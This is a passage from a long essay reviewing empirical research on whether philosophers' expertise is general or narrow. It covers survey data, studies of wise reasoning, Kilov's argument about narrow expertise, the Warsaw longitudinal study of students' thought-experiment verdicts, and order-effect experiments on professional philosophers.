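The survey gives clearer evidence that knowledge is specialised. All 1,785 participants were offered Newcomb's problem, and about 40% skipped it or said they did not know enough to answer, compared with about 3% for the trolley problem. More than 60% of those offered the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with it. If a test of general philosophical ability used Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, many professional philosophers would need to be taught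 the background first.

### How views hang together

Bourget and Chalmers also checked whether a philosopher's answer to one question predicts her answers to others. Some answers are closely related. Believing in God correlates with accepting the design explanation of fine-tuning (0.72), and thinking that one would survive having one's brain replaced by a digital copy correlates with thinking that one would survive teletransportation (0.65). In both pairs, one answer gives people a reason to accept the other.

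Apart from such pairs, the answers are only loosely correlated. The dimension that best summarises them accounts for 12.3% of the variation in philosophers' answers, and the next best for 8.8%. The first roughly separates people who trust reason as a source of knowledge and believe in objective moral truths from people who don't. Both dimensions account for far less of the variation than the general factor does in intelligence tests.

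This is not evidence for the bundle view, because the survey records opinions, and two excellent philosophers can disagree about almost everything on it. Even a stronger pattern might only show that some philosophers are religious and others are not. Correlated scores on tests of ability would also not prove that a single ability underlies them.

### What philosophers believe about talent

Many philosophers seem to believe that success in their field depends on a gift. In *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines*, Leslie, Cimpian and colleagues (2015) asked more than 1,800 academics in 30 fields at US universities how strongly they agreed with such claims, for example that a top scholar in their field needs a special aptitude that can't be taught. Philosophers were among those who agreed most strongly. Fields whose members put more emphasis on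 brilliance also awarded a smaller share of their doctorates to women.

This belief resembles the talent version of the general-capacity view but is not evidence for it. Academics reported what they thought success requires, and nobody checked their opinions against the quality of anyone's work. The questions also did not distinguish a talent for all of philosophy from a talent for logic or ethics. Someone could believe that the best ethicists are born with a gift for ethics that would be useless in metaphysics.

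The belief may still influence who becomes a philosopher. If students who doubt their own brilliance avoid the subject, or if teachers encourage only those who seem quick, professional philosophers will be unusually confident and quick, even if slower people could have done the work just as well. Researchers who test philosophers might then wrongly conclude that philosophy requires these traits.

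### Wise reasoning

Philosophers disagree about whether their aim is wisdom. In the PhilPapers survey, 56% of respondents chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy, 42% chose truth or knowledge, and 31% chose wisdom (they could choose more than one). Psychologists who study wisdom mostly look at how people handle problems in their own lives, especially conflicts with others.

The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues break wise reasoning into five parts: intellectual humility, considering other people's perspectives, recognising that a situation can change and turn out in different ways, looking for a compromise, and imagining how a conflict would look to an outsider. In some studies, raters look for these features in what people say or write about a problem. In others, people relive a recent conflict and report what they did at the time, using the 21-item Situated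 Wise Reasoning Scale. The items include putting oneself in the other person's shoes and checking whether one's own opinion might be wrong.

Prinzing and Vazquez gave this scale to their first-week philosophy students. The students reported slightly more intellectual humility than every other group. They were no more likely than other adults to take the other person's perspective or imagine an outsider's. They scored higher on considering several outcomes than people with graduate degrees, but no higher than people with some college education. The parts of wise reasoning can therefore vary separately, and someone who is quick to doubt her own opinion may not be especially good at seeing another person's side. The students' higher humility also depended on the measure, since their scores were ordinary on a questionnaire about how humble they were in general.

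How wisely a person reasons also varies a good deal from one situation to the next. In *Wise Reasoning in the Face of Everyday Life Challenges* (2016), Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen had people keep a diary of their daily difficulties and how they thought about them. The same person reasoned more wisely on some occasions than on others, and more wisely when other people were present than when alone.

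One of the best-known differences is between other people's problems and one's own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named it after the biblical king who gave wise advice to others but managed his own life badly. They asked people in relationships to imagine either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a friend's partner had. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem, and older adults showed this gap as well as younger ones. It disappeared when people thought about their own problem from a distance, as if it were happening to someone else. They must therefore have been capable of reasoning wisely about their own lives, even though they did not do it without prompting. A philosopher may have similar trouble with objections to a theory she has defended for twenty years, though she would spot the same objections at once in a colleague's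 theory. (This is an extrapolation, because the experiments were about relationships.)

Other psychologists treat wisdom as a lasting quality of a person. Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale measures a desire to understand life, an ability to look at events from several perspectives, and compassion. Wisdom can be a lasting quality even if people's scores change a lot from day to day. If lasting differences between people accounted for only 25% of the variation in daily wisdom scores, and day-to-day changes for the other 75%, two days' scores from the same people would correlate at just 0.25. But averaging each person's scores over nine days would cut the day-to-day variation to a ninth, or 75/9 = 8.3. Lasting differences would then account for 25/(25 + 8.3), or 75%, of the variation in the averages. These numbers are invented, but they show how wisdom could be a stable trait even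 if a single day's score is a poor measure of it.

People can also learn to reason more wisely, at least for a while. In *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Grossmann and colleagues had people write about each day's most important experience for a month, some in the third person and others in the first. The third-person group came to reason more wisely about conflicts with others, and a second, week-long experiment had a similar result. This is some evidence that people can learn a method and use it on new problems. However, all of the problems were conflicts with other people, so we can't tell whether the exercise would help anyone with population ethics.

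## What expertise in other fields suggests about philosophers

Psychologists have studied experts in games, sport, medicine and many other fields, and they usually find that expert skill is narrow. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, call this one of the main findings of the research: people who perform outstandingly in one field gain little from it in others. Skill at escaping checkmate, for example, has nothing to do with skill at detecting fraud. Kilov applies the finding to philosophers in an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

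1. Expertise rarely carries over to other tasks, even when the tasks look similar.
2. Philosophy is broad, and its problems differ greatly from one another.
3. So a philosopher's skill with one problem should not carry over to problems with which she has no special experience.

Kilov starts with ethics, where bioethicists have to read medical papers and political philosophers have to read economics. Even a shared word can be misleading. Some philosophers who defend objective moral truths rely on an evolutionary concept of "function", but bioethicists tend to avoid it because the biomedical sciences seem to use a different one. In Kilov's view, a person can therefore be an expert on cloning or on the just distribution of wealth, but hardly on ethics as a whole. If skill does not carry over within ethics, it is even less likely to carry over from ethics to epistemology. This view is close to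 the restricted model.

Few people would deny that philosophy is too large for anyone to master all of it, as Kilov acknowledges. His controversial claim is that philosophers also lack expert-level general skills, such as an ability to spot inconsistencies in an argument on any topic. The breadth of philosophy alone doesn't establish this, so his argument depends heavily on the first premise.

### How narrow expert skills are

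The best-known evidence comes from chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed players a chessboard for a few seconds and had them reconstruct the position from memory. Strong players remembered positions from real games far better than weak players did, but most of this advantage disappeared when Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random. Strong players apparently rely on recognising familiar groups of pieces, and by a later estimate they may know as many as 300,000 such groups.

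Other studies that Kilov cites test transfer more directly. In the video game Tetris, players rotate falling shapes to fit them together. Sims and Mayer (2002) asked skilled and less skilled players to rotate various shapes in their heads. The skilled players were better with Tetris shapes but not with letters and numbers. Novices who practised Tetris for 12 hours did not improve in general spatial ability.

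Van Sickle and colleagues (2007) tested surgeons on a virtual-reality simulator for keyhole surgery. Experience with the simulator predicted the surgeons' scores, but years in practice and the number of keyhole operations they had done did not. Sternberg and Frensch (1992) had expert and novice bridge players play under arbitrarily changed rules, and the changes harmed the experts' play more than the novices'.

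Experience can also hinder problem solving. In two studies, chess players solved four problems with the same trick and then faced a fifth that had a better solution. The experts missed the better solution, although almost all of them found it when they saw that problem by itself.

The surgeons' scores may only mean that the simulator was a poor imitation of surgery. The bridge experts started at a higher level than the novices, so they may still have played better after a larger decline. Changing the rules of bridge is also unlike moving from epistemology to population ethics, because an inference that is invalid in one field is invalid in the other. The Tetris study is stronger evidence that skills are narrow, because rotating a letter seems to require much the same ability as rotating a Tetris piece, yet the players' skill did not carry over.

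Kilov's conclusion also leaves room for partial transfer, because he denies only that philosophers have general skills at an expert level. Suppose that on a test of population ethics, specialists averaged 80 points, epistemologists 60 and people without philosophical training 40. Kilov could point out that the epistemologists are not experts on population ethics. A defender of the general-capacity view could reply that half of the specialists' advantage over untrained people came from something epistemologists share.

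### Rules of thumb and the knowledge they require

Kilov gives two reasons why a general rule of thumb may be of little use to someone who doesn't know the subject. One is that she may not recognise that it applies. He imagines driving the 250 km from Canberra to Sydney and taking 100 evenly spaced photos, with the first in Canberra and the last in Sydney. The photos should be 250/99, or about 2.53 km, apart, because there are only 99 gaps between them, but many people divide 250 by 100 and answer 2.5 km. Most people know enough arithmetic to solve the problem but do not notice what kind of problem it is. Someone who builds fences might see it at once, because a fence also needs one more post than it has gaps.

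The other reason is that she may recognise that a rule applies and still be unable to apply it. Kilov knows that a study of a new way to teach mathematics should have a control group of children similar to those taught the new way. But children differ in their parents' education, their family's income and the board games they played when they were small, and any of these might matter. Only someone who knows the research on mathematics teaching can tell which differences are important.

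The photo problem partly counts against Kilov's argument, because it shows that general methods can sometimes make up for a failure to recognise a type of problem. To explain the mistake, Kilov asks the reader to imagine taking only two photos. Dividing 250 by two would put the second photo halfway to Sydney, so dividing by the number of photos must be wrong. Trying a very small case is a general rule of thumb that a person can use without ever having built a fence.

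The control-group example is more convincing, but it shows only that a general method is not enough. As in process overlap theory, a problem may require several things together, here both a method and local knowledge. Suppose that training raises a philosopher's chance of using the right method from 50% to 90%. If she has a 90% chance of knowing the relevant facts, her chance of solving the problem rises from 45% (0.9 × 0.5) to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If she has only a 10% chance of knowing the facts, it rises from 5% to 9%. Researchers who tested her only on unfamiliar topics might conclude that she had learned no general method, when she only lacked the knowledge to use it.

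Kilov also doubts that high-level strategy distinguishes experts. In 1998 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary chess a month earlier. Because the computers handled the short-term tactics, Kilov infers that Kasparov's usual advantage came from years of studying tactical patterns. Similarly, philosophers may easily learn to "look for hidden assumptions" but need long familiarity with a topic to find the assumption that matters. However, a single match is weak evidence about expertise in chess, let alone in philosophy.

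### Games, reading and argument

Chess and Tetris have fixed rules, whereas philosophers can argue about the rules as they go along. Kilov admits that his account of expertise fits games more naturally than it fits philosophy. He thinks the comparison still holds, because people who argue with each other must share some standards, such as consistency.

He also grants that some skills generalise widely. Although he mostly reads philosophy, he could read a novel or a work from another discipline with little loss of skill. But he expects to struggle with papers in physics or philology, and suspects that skills become narrower as tasks become more demanding. If he is right, a philosopher might spot a simple contradiction in any subject but find a subtle one only in her own. A test of short, easy arguments would then make philosophical competence look more general than it is.

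Philosophers also train differently from chess players. In WOSU's *How (And When) To Think Like A Philosopher* (2017), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out that philosophy students study the structure of arguments on a wide range of topics, from the meaning of words to animal minds. She thinks this may make philosophy unusually good at teaching general-purpose tools. Similarly, a Tetris player who practised rotating hundreds of different shapes might learn something more general than one who saw only the standard pieces. But professional philosophers specialise, so any advantage may come mostly from their early training.

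Ganeri observes that philosophers question speakers from every subfield, which might seem to count against Kilov's view. Kilov replies that philosophers are poorly placed to judge how well they do this. They are likely to remember an outsider's brilliant question and forget the weak ones, and the idea that they can contribute to any discussion is flattering. He compares them to a doctor who estimates a disease's recovery rate from the patients she happens to remember. He suggests it would be better to record every question in a sample of seminars and work out what proportion came from people without expertise on the topic.

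That count would show who speaks but not how good their questions are. Researchers would also need judges to score each question from a transcript without knowing who asked it. The judges would probably have to be specialists, who may undervalue a naive question that challenges an assumption they all share. Even so, the study would be fairly cheap and would test philosophers on something they actually do.

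### Hájek's collection of philosophical moves

The philosopher Alan Hájek has collected rules of thumb that seem to work across philosophy. Hájek, in *Creating heuristics for philosophical creativity*, contrasts this approach with the romantic picture of a genius who waits for a flash of insight. Daily Nous' *A Taxonomy of “Philosophy Moves” (updated)* (2025) lists many of his suggestions, alongside others by David Kelley. Three of Hájek's are:

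- **Check extreme cases.** Someone who doubts that every event has a cause can start with the first event, since nothing came before it to cause it.
- **Apply a claim to itself.** On one theory, how strongly a person believes something is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet on it. But she can be confident that she will make no bets today, and it is hard to see how a betting price could measure that belief.
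- **Turn an argument about space into one about time, or the reverse.** It would be absurd to care less about people merely because they live further away. Derek Parfit used a comparison of this kind to argue against caring less about what happens merely because it is further in the future.

The same moves evidently occur in many subfields, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every philosophical problem requires entirely different skills. Kilov can accept this, since he agrees that philosophers sometimes carry ideas from one area to another, and he cites Hájek for good examples. But he thinks they succeed only because they have also spent time gaining knowledge and skills in the new area. Parfit, for instance, was not a beginner when he came to the ethics of future people.

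Hájek's examples cannot settle whether Kilov is right, because they are mostly successes. We don't know how often philosophers tried the same moves and failed, or whether the people who used a move well in ethics could also have used it well in the theory of probability. A better test would be to teach students one move with examples from a single subfield and see whether they use it unprompted on problems from another.

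The students would also have to learn when not to use it. One of Hájek's tips is to be suspicious of the word "the", since "the right thing to do" presupposes that exactly one thing is right. Lombrozo suggests that such habits are hard to acquire because they conflict with normal conversation, in which people charitably fill in what others leave vague. For example, if someone says that everyone likes a good book, it is usually unhelpful to object that newborn babies don't.

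In the comments on the Daily Nous post, a new graduate student says that Hájek's papers have helped more with understanding articles than with writing. Another reader, Julian, asks how philosophers know that these moves are good, and suggests that the moves may only be good at convincing other philosophers. Kenny Easwaran replies that people can learn that a move often helps without knowing why, just as botanists can learn that bark and leaves are useful for identifying trees. Julian answers that some features botanists once took as signs of kinship turned out to have evolved separately in unrelated plants.

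### The problem of feedback

Julian's worry also applies to philosophical training in general. Psychologists have found that experienced people clearly outperform novices in some fields, such as chess, weather forecasting and judging livestock. In others, including clinical psychiatry, financial advice and long-term political forecasting, they often don't. A common explanation is the difference in feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, but a political forecaster may wait ten years.

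Weinberg and colleagues used this research to challenge the expertise defence. In the successful fields, they wrote, trainees meet "a truly vast array of cases, with clear verdicts swiftly realized". They looked for something comparable in philosophers' training and did not find it. This casts doubt on each of their three candidates for what philosophers gain from training:

- **Better concepts.** Philosophers would need feedback to tune their concepts, and they have no independent way to discover that they have been attending to the wrong feature of the stopped-clock case.
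- **Established theories.** Applying a theory to a case helps only if the theory is right. A verdict that comes from a theory is also poor evidence for that theory.
- **Practical know-how with imagined cases.** A philosopher who has considered hundreds of imagined cases may only have become quicker and more confident, because nobody could tell her which of her verdicts were correct.

Weinberg and colleagues suspect that philosophers are "mildly self-deceived" about how much their training has improved their judgment, as respected experts in several other fields have been. They allow a few exceptions, such as the distinction between mentioning a word (as in "'Paris' has five letters") and using it (as in "Paris has two million inhabitants").

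Bach thinks that philosophy's problem, if it has one, is that philosophers often disagree about what would show that a theory is mistaken. Members of a parole board, by contrast, know what would count as a mistake, even though they may never hear whether a released prisoner reoffended. Without some way to recognise success, even abundant feedback is useless or worse. Bach gives the example of a quack who promptly corrects his pupils' use of snake oil. The pupils become very good at following his rules but never learn to cure anyone. A philosophy teacher who marks students down for unusual verdicts may be teaching them in the same way.

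Bach nevertheless thinks the qualities of theories, such as simplicity and the ability to unify many facts, might provide feedback. A philosopher can notice that her theory has become more complicated with each new exception. Philosophers could use this feedback in every subfield, which would suit the general-capacity view. But it helps her find the truth only if simpler and more unified theories are more likely to be true, and philosophers disagree about that too.

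### Who has to provide the evidence

In "Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof" (2011), Timothy Williamson argues that we can reasonably presume that philosophers have expertise until someone shows otherwise. Most of us believe that physicists are much better than lay people at the thinking physics requires, although few of us have seen an experiment that tests this. Williamson also argues that research on expertise gives no grounds for treating thought experiments differently from other philosophical skills. The critics accept that philosophical training improves close reading and informal argument. If those skills can develop with the feedback philosophers get, he sees no reason why skill with thought experiments should not.

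Kilov answers that philosophers could be compared with other experts instead. In research by Philip Tetlock, political experts, including professors of political science, predicted events no better than the average reader of the *New York Times*. We also trust physicists not just because of their training but because other people can check their predictions and use machines based on their theories.

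Williamson's comparison between skills is harder to answer, but the skills may differ in the feedback they receive more than he allows. If a student misreads a text, her teacher can point to the sentence she overlooked. If her argument is invalid, a classmate can describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and she will usually see the problem. But if she gives an unpopular verdict on a case, her teacher and classmates can only tell her that they disagree. Philosophers may therefore become reliable at finding gaps in arguments on many topics without becoming better at judging cases.

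Nado says in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the debate has been about who has the burden of proof. Egler and Ross want both sides to collect evidence on particular skills instead, and researchers have begun to test philosophers for biases directly. Even if we presume that philosophers are experts, we still would not know how general their expertise is. People who trust physicists, for example, do not assume that a specialist in fluids can answer questions about black holes.

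### Bach's reply from research on analogy

Bach (2019), in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, gives three reasons why the research is less damaging than the critics believe. The first is that most of the studies are about predicting events, intervening in them, or sorting things into fixed categories, while philosophers mainly try to explain things and work out what the categories should be. That description of philosophy fits theory building well, but it fits case judgments less well, because deciding whether the person with the stopped clock has knowledge looks a lot like sorting.

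The second reason is that researchers often compare experts with statistical formulas rather than with novices. In Pennsylvania, officials assessed prisoners in four stages before deciding whether to parole them. A formula predicted who would reoffend better than they did, using only the number of previous convictions, the type of offence and the number of prison rules broken. But experts can lose to a formula and still beat novices, as stock analysts did in one study that Bach cites. Someone also had to work out which facts to put into the formula. Tetlock did compare political experts with ordinary readers, though, so this reply does not cover every case.

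Finally, Bach argues that experts do some things well even where feedback is poor. In a study by Hillel Einhorn (1972), doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the individual features they recorded did when Einhorn combined them in a formula. Philosophers may likewise be good at identifying the considerations that bear on a question but much less reliable at combining them into a verdict.

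Bach's most relevant example for the question of generality is research on analogy by Dedre Gentner and others. When novices face a new problem, they tend to remember problems that look like it on the surface, whereas experts tend to remember ones with the same underlying structure. Suppose two students are solving a conditional probability problem that happens to mention crude oil. One remembers an earlier problem about the density of crude oil. The other remembers a probability problem about soil erosion, which will help her. People learn to recognize underlying structure partly by comparing examples and noticing what they have in common, and experiments suggest they can do so without anyone telling them whether they are right.

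The same research helps to explain Kilov's photo problem. Photos along a road and posts in a fence look different, but a person who had compared several such cases would be more likely to notice their shared structure. Kilov and Bach can therefore agree that experts succeed by recognising patterns, though Kilov stresses how much local knowledge this requires, while Bach stresses that philosophers often borrow ideas from other areas.

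How far a philosopher's skill carries over to new problems may depend on which problems she has compared. An epistemologist who has spent fifteen years comparing cases of lucky true belief may have learned only the patterns of luck. If she has also compared arguments from ethics, economics and statistics, she may know that an average can rise without anyone becoming better off, as when the weakest student leaves a class. That would give her a better chance of seeing why average happiness is a bad measure in population ethics. But a familiar pattern can mislead her if the two problems differ in a relevant way, and Bach admits that recalling structurally similar cases is no advantage if the claims carried over are false. Most of the experiments he cites involved subjects such as mathematics, physics and negotiation, in which researchers could tell whether the analogy had led to a good answer.

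## A study that followed philosophy students for over three years

Chess players and surgeons are only indirect evidence about philosophers. A more direct test is to teach people one part of philosophy and see whether their judgments change in other parts. At the University of Warsaw, Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel came close to this by giving students the same ten thought experiments up to seven times over three and a half years. Philosophers debated the results in October 2023, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?*

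### Two groups and ten cases

The researchers recruited 226 undergraduates who began their degrees in 2017 or 2018. Some studied philosophy, and the rest studied cognitive science and served as a control group. The students answered the questionnaire at the start of each of their six semesters and once more in the autumn after the programme ended.

For each case, students gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two into one score. A fully confident "yes" scored +5, a very hesitant "yes" +1, a very hesitant "no" −1 and a fully confident "no" −5. When the options were not "yes" and "no", the textbook answer counted as positive.

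Warsaw's philosophy programme is fairly fixed, so the researchers knew roughly when students would study each topic. Students take epistemology in the first year, ethics and ontology (the study of what exists) in the second, and the history of analytic philosophy, which includes philosophy of language and mind, in the third. The subfield model therefore predicts changes on all the knowledge cases in the first year and on all the ethics cases in the second, while the method model predicts changes on all ten cases regardless of the course.

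### Three cases about knowledge

Students discussed two of the three epistemology cases thoroughly in their first semester.

- **The Gettier case.** In the usual version of this story, a man believes that his friend drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. Unknown to him, a thief has taken the Buick and she has replaced it with another American car. As with the stopped clock, the textbook answer is that he does not know.
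- **Fake Barns.** A driver sees a barn by the road and believes that it is a barn. He is right, but the area is full of convincing barn fronts with nothing behind them, and he could easily have been looking at one of those. The textbook answer is again that he does not know.
- **Truetemp.** Unknown to Mr Truetemp, the wiring in his brain makes his estimates of temperature perfectly accurate. He believes that his room is at 71 degrees, and it is. The textbook answer is that he does not know this, because he has no idea why he should trust the thought. Philosophers use the case against theories on which a reliable source is enough for knowledge. As far as the researchers knew, no undergraduate course covered it.

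On the Gettier case, most students in both groups gave the textbook answer, "he does not know", at the start. After one semester, the philosophy students' average had moved a further 1.6 points towards that answer, while the controls' average had moved slightly away from it. The estimated difference between the two changes was 2.26 points (*b* = −2.26).

The change on Fake Barns was more striking because the philosophy students reversed their verdict. At first they tended to say that the driver knows. Members of the public also tend to attribute knowledge in such cases, though less readily than in ordinary ones (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments*). After a semester of epistemology, the students tended to say that he does not know (*b* = −1.86), and they continued to do so for the rest of the study. Both shifts remained when the researchers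 looked only at students who had missed at most one of the last two questionnaires.

The Truetemp result is harder to interpret because the difference between the groups' changes (*b* = −2.25, almost the same as for the Gettier case) came mostly from the controls, who moved 1.67 points towards saying that Mr Truetemp knows. The philosophy students moved only about 0.6 points towards the textbook answer (1.67 − 2.25 = −0.58), and their average stayed near the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore see little sign that what students learned about the other two cases carried over to Truetemp.

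This reading is reasonable, but the evidence is less clear than the conclusion suggests. The cognitive science students were the control group, so their answers should show how the philosophy students would have answered without their course. If so, epistemology kept the philosophy students from drifting towards the opposite verdict, which would be a form of transfer. However, nobody knows why the cognitive science students drifted. They had not yet taken any philosophy at university, and their answers to the other two cases hardly changed.

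### The other seven cases

| Case | Question | Textbook answer | Coverage in philosophy courses | Philosophy students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist | You wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Do you have a duty to stay connected? | No | Second-year ethics | Moved towards "yes" for one semester, then back |
| Frankfurt | Frank kills Furt, but could not have avoided doing so. Is he responsible? | Yes | Brief mention at the end of the second year | "Yes" throughout, firmer at the end |
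| Experience Machine | Would you swap real life for a machine that gives you pleasant experiences? | No | None | "No" throughout |
| Gödel/Schmidt | A speaker knows of Gödel only as the author of a proof, which Gödel in fact stole from Schmidt. Whom does he mean by "Gödel"? | The thief | Second and third years | Moved towards "the thief" in the first year |
| Twin Earth | A liquid on another planet seems just like water but has a different chemical make-up. Is it water? | No | Several courses | "No" throughout, but less firm |
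| Harmful side effect | Someone's action hurts another person as a side effect. Did he do it intentionally? | "Yes" in most earlier surveys | Brief mention in a third-year option | Leaned towards "no" |
| Teleportation | A faulty teleporter produces two copies of a traveller. Which one is the traveller? | Neither | Related cases in the second year | No clear preference |

The ethics cases do not show a skill spreading through a subfield. During their first semester of ethics, philosophy students moved about one point away from the textbook answer on the Violinist, and moved back during the second. The researchers suspect that ethics teachers are more likely than epistemology teachers to encourage students to question the accepted verdict.

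They also link the change on the Frankfurt case to the ethics course, but students heard the case mentioned at the end of their fourth semester, about a year before their answers changed between the sixth and seventh questionnaires. The change may be due to chance. The researchers analysed answers to 12 questions (three of them about Frank) over six intervals, which makes 72 possible changes from one questionnaire to the next. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3.6 of these would look significant even if nothing had changed. The shifts on Gettier and Fake Barns are much more convincing, because they were large and came when the researchers expected them.

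The Experience Machine, which the ethics course left out, is the researchers' main evidence that training in ethics does not affect all ethics cases, but it is weak evidence. Most students were already fairly confident that they would stay in the real world, so their answers could not move much closer to the textbook answer. The question also asked what they would choose, and a person might understand the ethics of the case better without wanting anything different.

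Two results from the philosophy of language puzzled the researchers. On Gödel/Schmidt, philosophy students moved towards the textbook answer during their second semester, before the ontology course in which the researchers expected them to meet the case. A teacher may have mentioned it in the first-year logic course, but the researchers could not check, because they did not start asking until the fourth semester which cases students had discussed. On Twin Earth, both groups became less confident that the liquid is not water, although the philosophy students met the case in several courses. The researchers wonder whether university makes students more cautious in general, but if so, confidence should have fallen in the same way on other cases, and it did not.

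### Who enrolled and who dropped out

At the start, the philosophy students differed considerably from the controls on only two cases, Fake Barns and the harmful side effect. Most of the later gap on Fake Barns, and nearly all of the gap on Gettier, developed after they enrolled.

To see whether students with unorthodox verdicts tend to leave philosophy, the researchers compared the first answers of students who later completed the third questionnaire with those of students who did not. The two groups were similar in size, and their answers did not differ significantly on any case. This makes it less likely that dissenters were leaving in large numbers, but students could have stopped answering questionnaires and stayed in the programme. The comparison also doesn't show who goes on to a doctorate. Because so many students had stopped responding by the third questionnaire, the study provides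 much better evidence about first-year epistemology than about later courses.

### A skill or a set of accepted answers?

The researchers assume that philosophical training produces some skill, then compare their three models of case judgment. The method model fails because the students' verdicts changed on only some cases. The subfield model fails because verdicts on Fake Barns changed while verdicts on Truetemp hardly did. That leaves the restricted model, but it would fit the results even if every case required its own skill, and the researchers do not think the ability to judge a single case deserves to be called a skill.

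They therefore prefer a simpler explanation. Philosophy courses require students to know the standard verdict on certain cases, and many students adopt it without much thought. In an informal survey after the study, the epistemology teachers all said they had taken care to make sure students understood the Gettier and Fake Barns cases, which were the cases with the biggest shifts. The researchers admit that their explanation does not account for why philosophy students became less sure of the textbook answer on Twin Earth.

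The researchers also considered ways to defend the idea of a broader skill. Perhaps students learned something in their first year that helps with both knowledge and names, which would explain the changes on Gettier, Fake Barns and Gödel/Schmidt, or some skills might take longer than three years to develop. They rejected these ideas as ad hoc, since nobody has explained why one skill would affect Gödel/Schmidt but not Twin Earth.

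However, the study could not distinguish students who had memorised the verdicts on Gettier and Fake Barns from students who had understood why luck is incompatible with knowledge. Both cases involve beliefs that are true by luck, and students discussed both in class. Mr Truetemp's estimates are always right, so they are not lucky, and even a student who had learned a great deal about luck would have no particular reason to change her verdict on him. A better test would have included a case of luck that the students had not been taught.

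Nobody seems to have repeated the study with other students, but two other studies bear on its explanation. Stępińska (2024), in *Argumenty czy intuicja*, interviewed 28 people about the stopped clock. Twelve were Warsaw philosophy students who had passed the compulsory epistemology course. Three of the 12 first said that the man who looks at the clock really knows the time, compared with one of the 16 people without philosophical training. One of the three said she was following her intuition, not what she had learned in class. The samples are tiny, but students may not always adopt the verdicts they are taught. Another student switched to "he knows" after deciding that, since nobody can have certain knowledge, we should judge the man by everyday standards.

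Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found a similar contrast between taught and untaught topics. They asked 137 students in a moral philosophy course at Princeton, and 62 other students, about 14 practical questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. By the end of the semester, the philosophy students had changed their views more than the others on the 12 topics the course covered. Oktar and colleagues found no change on seat belt laws and vaccine mandates, the two topics the course left out for lack of time.

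But they doubt that the students were copying anyone. The instructor kept his views private and disagreed with some of the changes. Views changed most on meat and luxury spending, where students began with broad agreement and ended up more divided. Students who came to rely less on intuition tended to change their views more.

The Princeton results suggest that students may learn arguments that apply only to particular topics, which would be something between gaining a skill and copying a teacher. An argument about the suffering of farm animals could give someone a good reason to change her mind about meat without bearing on her views about seat belts. Likewise, good arguments about luck may have persuaded the Warsaw students. This would still count against the idea that one philosophy course will improve judgment everywhere, though evidence from only two untaught topics is limited.

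### Controls, experts and verdicts

One commenter on Daily Nous objected that the controls were not lay people. Cognitive science students at Warsaw take 150 hours of compulsory philosophy, and both groups take the same 120-hour logic course in their first year. Maćkiewicz replied that everyone has some background in philosophy, and that the researchers at least knew what background these students had. The objection matters more for the later cases than for Gettier and Fake Barns, because the big shifts on those two came before the controls had taken any philosophy. Logic alone cannot explain these shifts, since the controls were learning it too. The logic course might still improve skills in both groups, but a comparison between them would miss this.

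Several commenters also objected that undergraduates are not experts. The researchers had suggested that professional philosophers have no special skill in judging cases either, and results from three years of undergraduate study can hardly establish that. Maćkiewicz answered that some supporters of the expertise defence, including Timothy Williamson, think the relevant skills begin to develop during a first degree. If so, some improvement should be visible by the end of the degree. But a small early improvement would be easy to miss with so few students left in the study, and graduate training may teach something different, so studies of professionals are a better test.

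Moving towards textbook answers also doesn't show that the students improved. If the public is right about Fake Barns, the epistemology course made the students' judgments about that case worse.

Another Daily Nous reader, a graduate student, pointed out that verdicts on cases are a small part of philosophy and that any expertise philosophers have should lie in reasoning and building arguments. On the Warsaw questionnaire, two students could give the same verdict with the same confidence, one for a good reason and the other for a bad one.

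Training could improve how people handle cases without changing their verdicts. *The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will* defends philosophers' expertise by arguing that training helps them understand cases correctly. In one experiment it describes, up to 80% of participants misunderstood a story in which earlier events completely determine what people do. Some thought, for example, that a person might still act differently. If someone misunderstands a case this way, her verdict is not really about that case.

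One question in the Warsaw study comes close to testing this kind of understanding. Besides asking whether Frank was responsible, the researchers asked whether he could have avoided killing Furt, which the story rules out. Philosophy students became more confident between the last two questionnaires that he could not. They may have become better at keeping to the terms of a thought experiment, but this is one result among many, and nearly all the studies that check whether people understand determinism have tested only novices.

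## Experiments comparing professional philosophers with other people

Three years of undergraduate study may not be enough to develop much skill at judging cases, so several researchers have tested professional philosophers instead. Most changed an irrelevant factor, such as the order of the cases, and checked whether philosophers' verdicts shifted less than other people's. A general method of handling thought experiments should help philosophers whichever factor the researchers change. If their skills are narrow, they should do better than other people in only some experiments.

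### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers, other academics and people without advanced degrees pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, based on the trolley problem, someone either pushes a person in front of a runaway boxcar or flips a switch that diverts it towards another person. A second pair was about moral luck, for example one drunk driver hitting a tree and another hitting a girl. The third contrasted doing harm with failing to help, for example taking a drowning man's life vest with not offering him one.

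People who read the pushing case first usually condemned the push and then tended to condemn flipping the switch as well. People who read the switch case first were more lenient about the switch, but they still condemned the push. The order therefore affected how many people rated the two acts as equally good or bad:

| Group | Equal ratings, switch case first | Equal ratings, pushing case first | Difference (percentage points) |
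|---|---|---|---|
| People without advanced degrees | 53% | 68% | 15 |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 |

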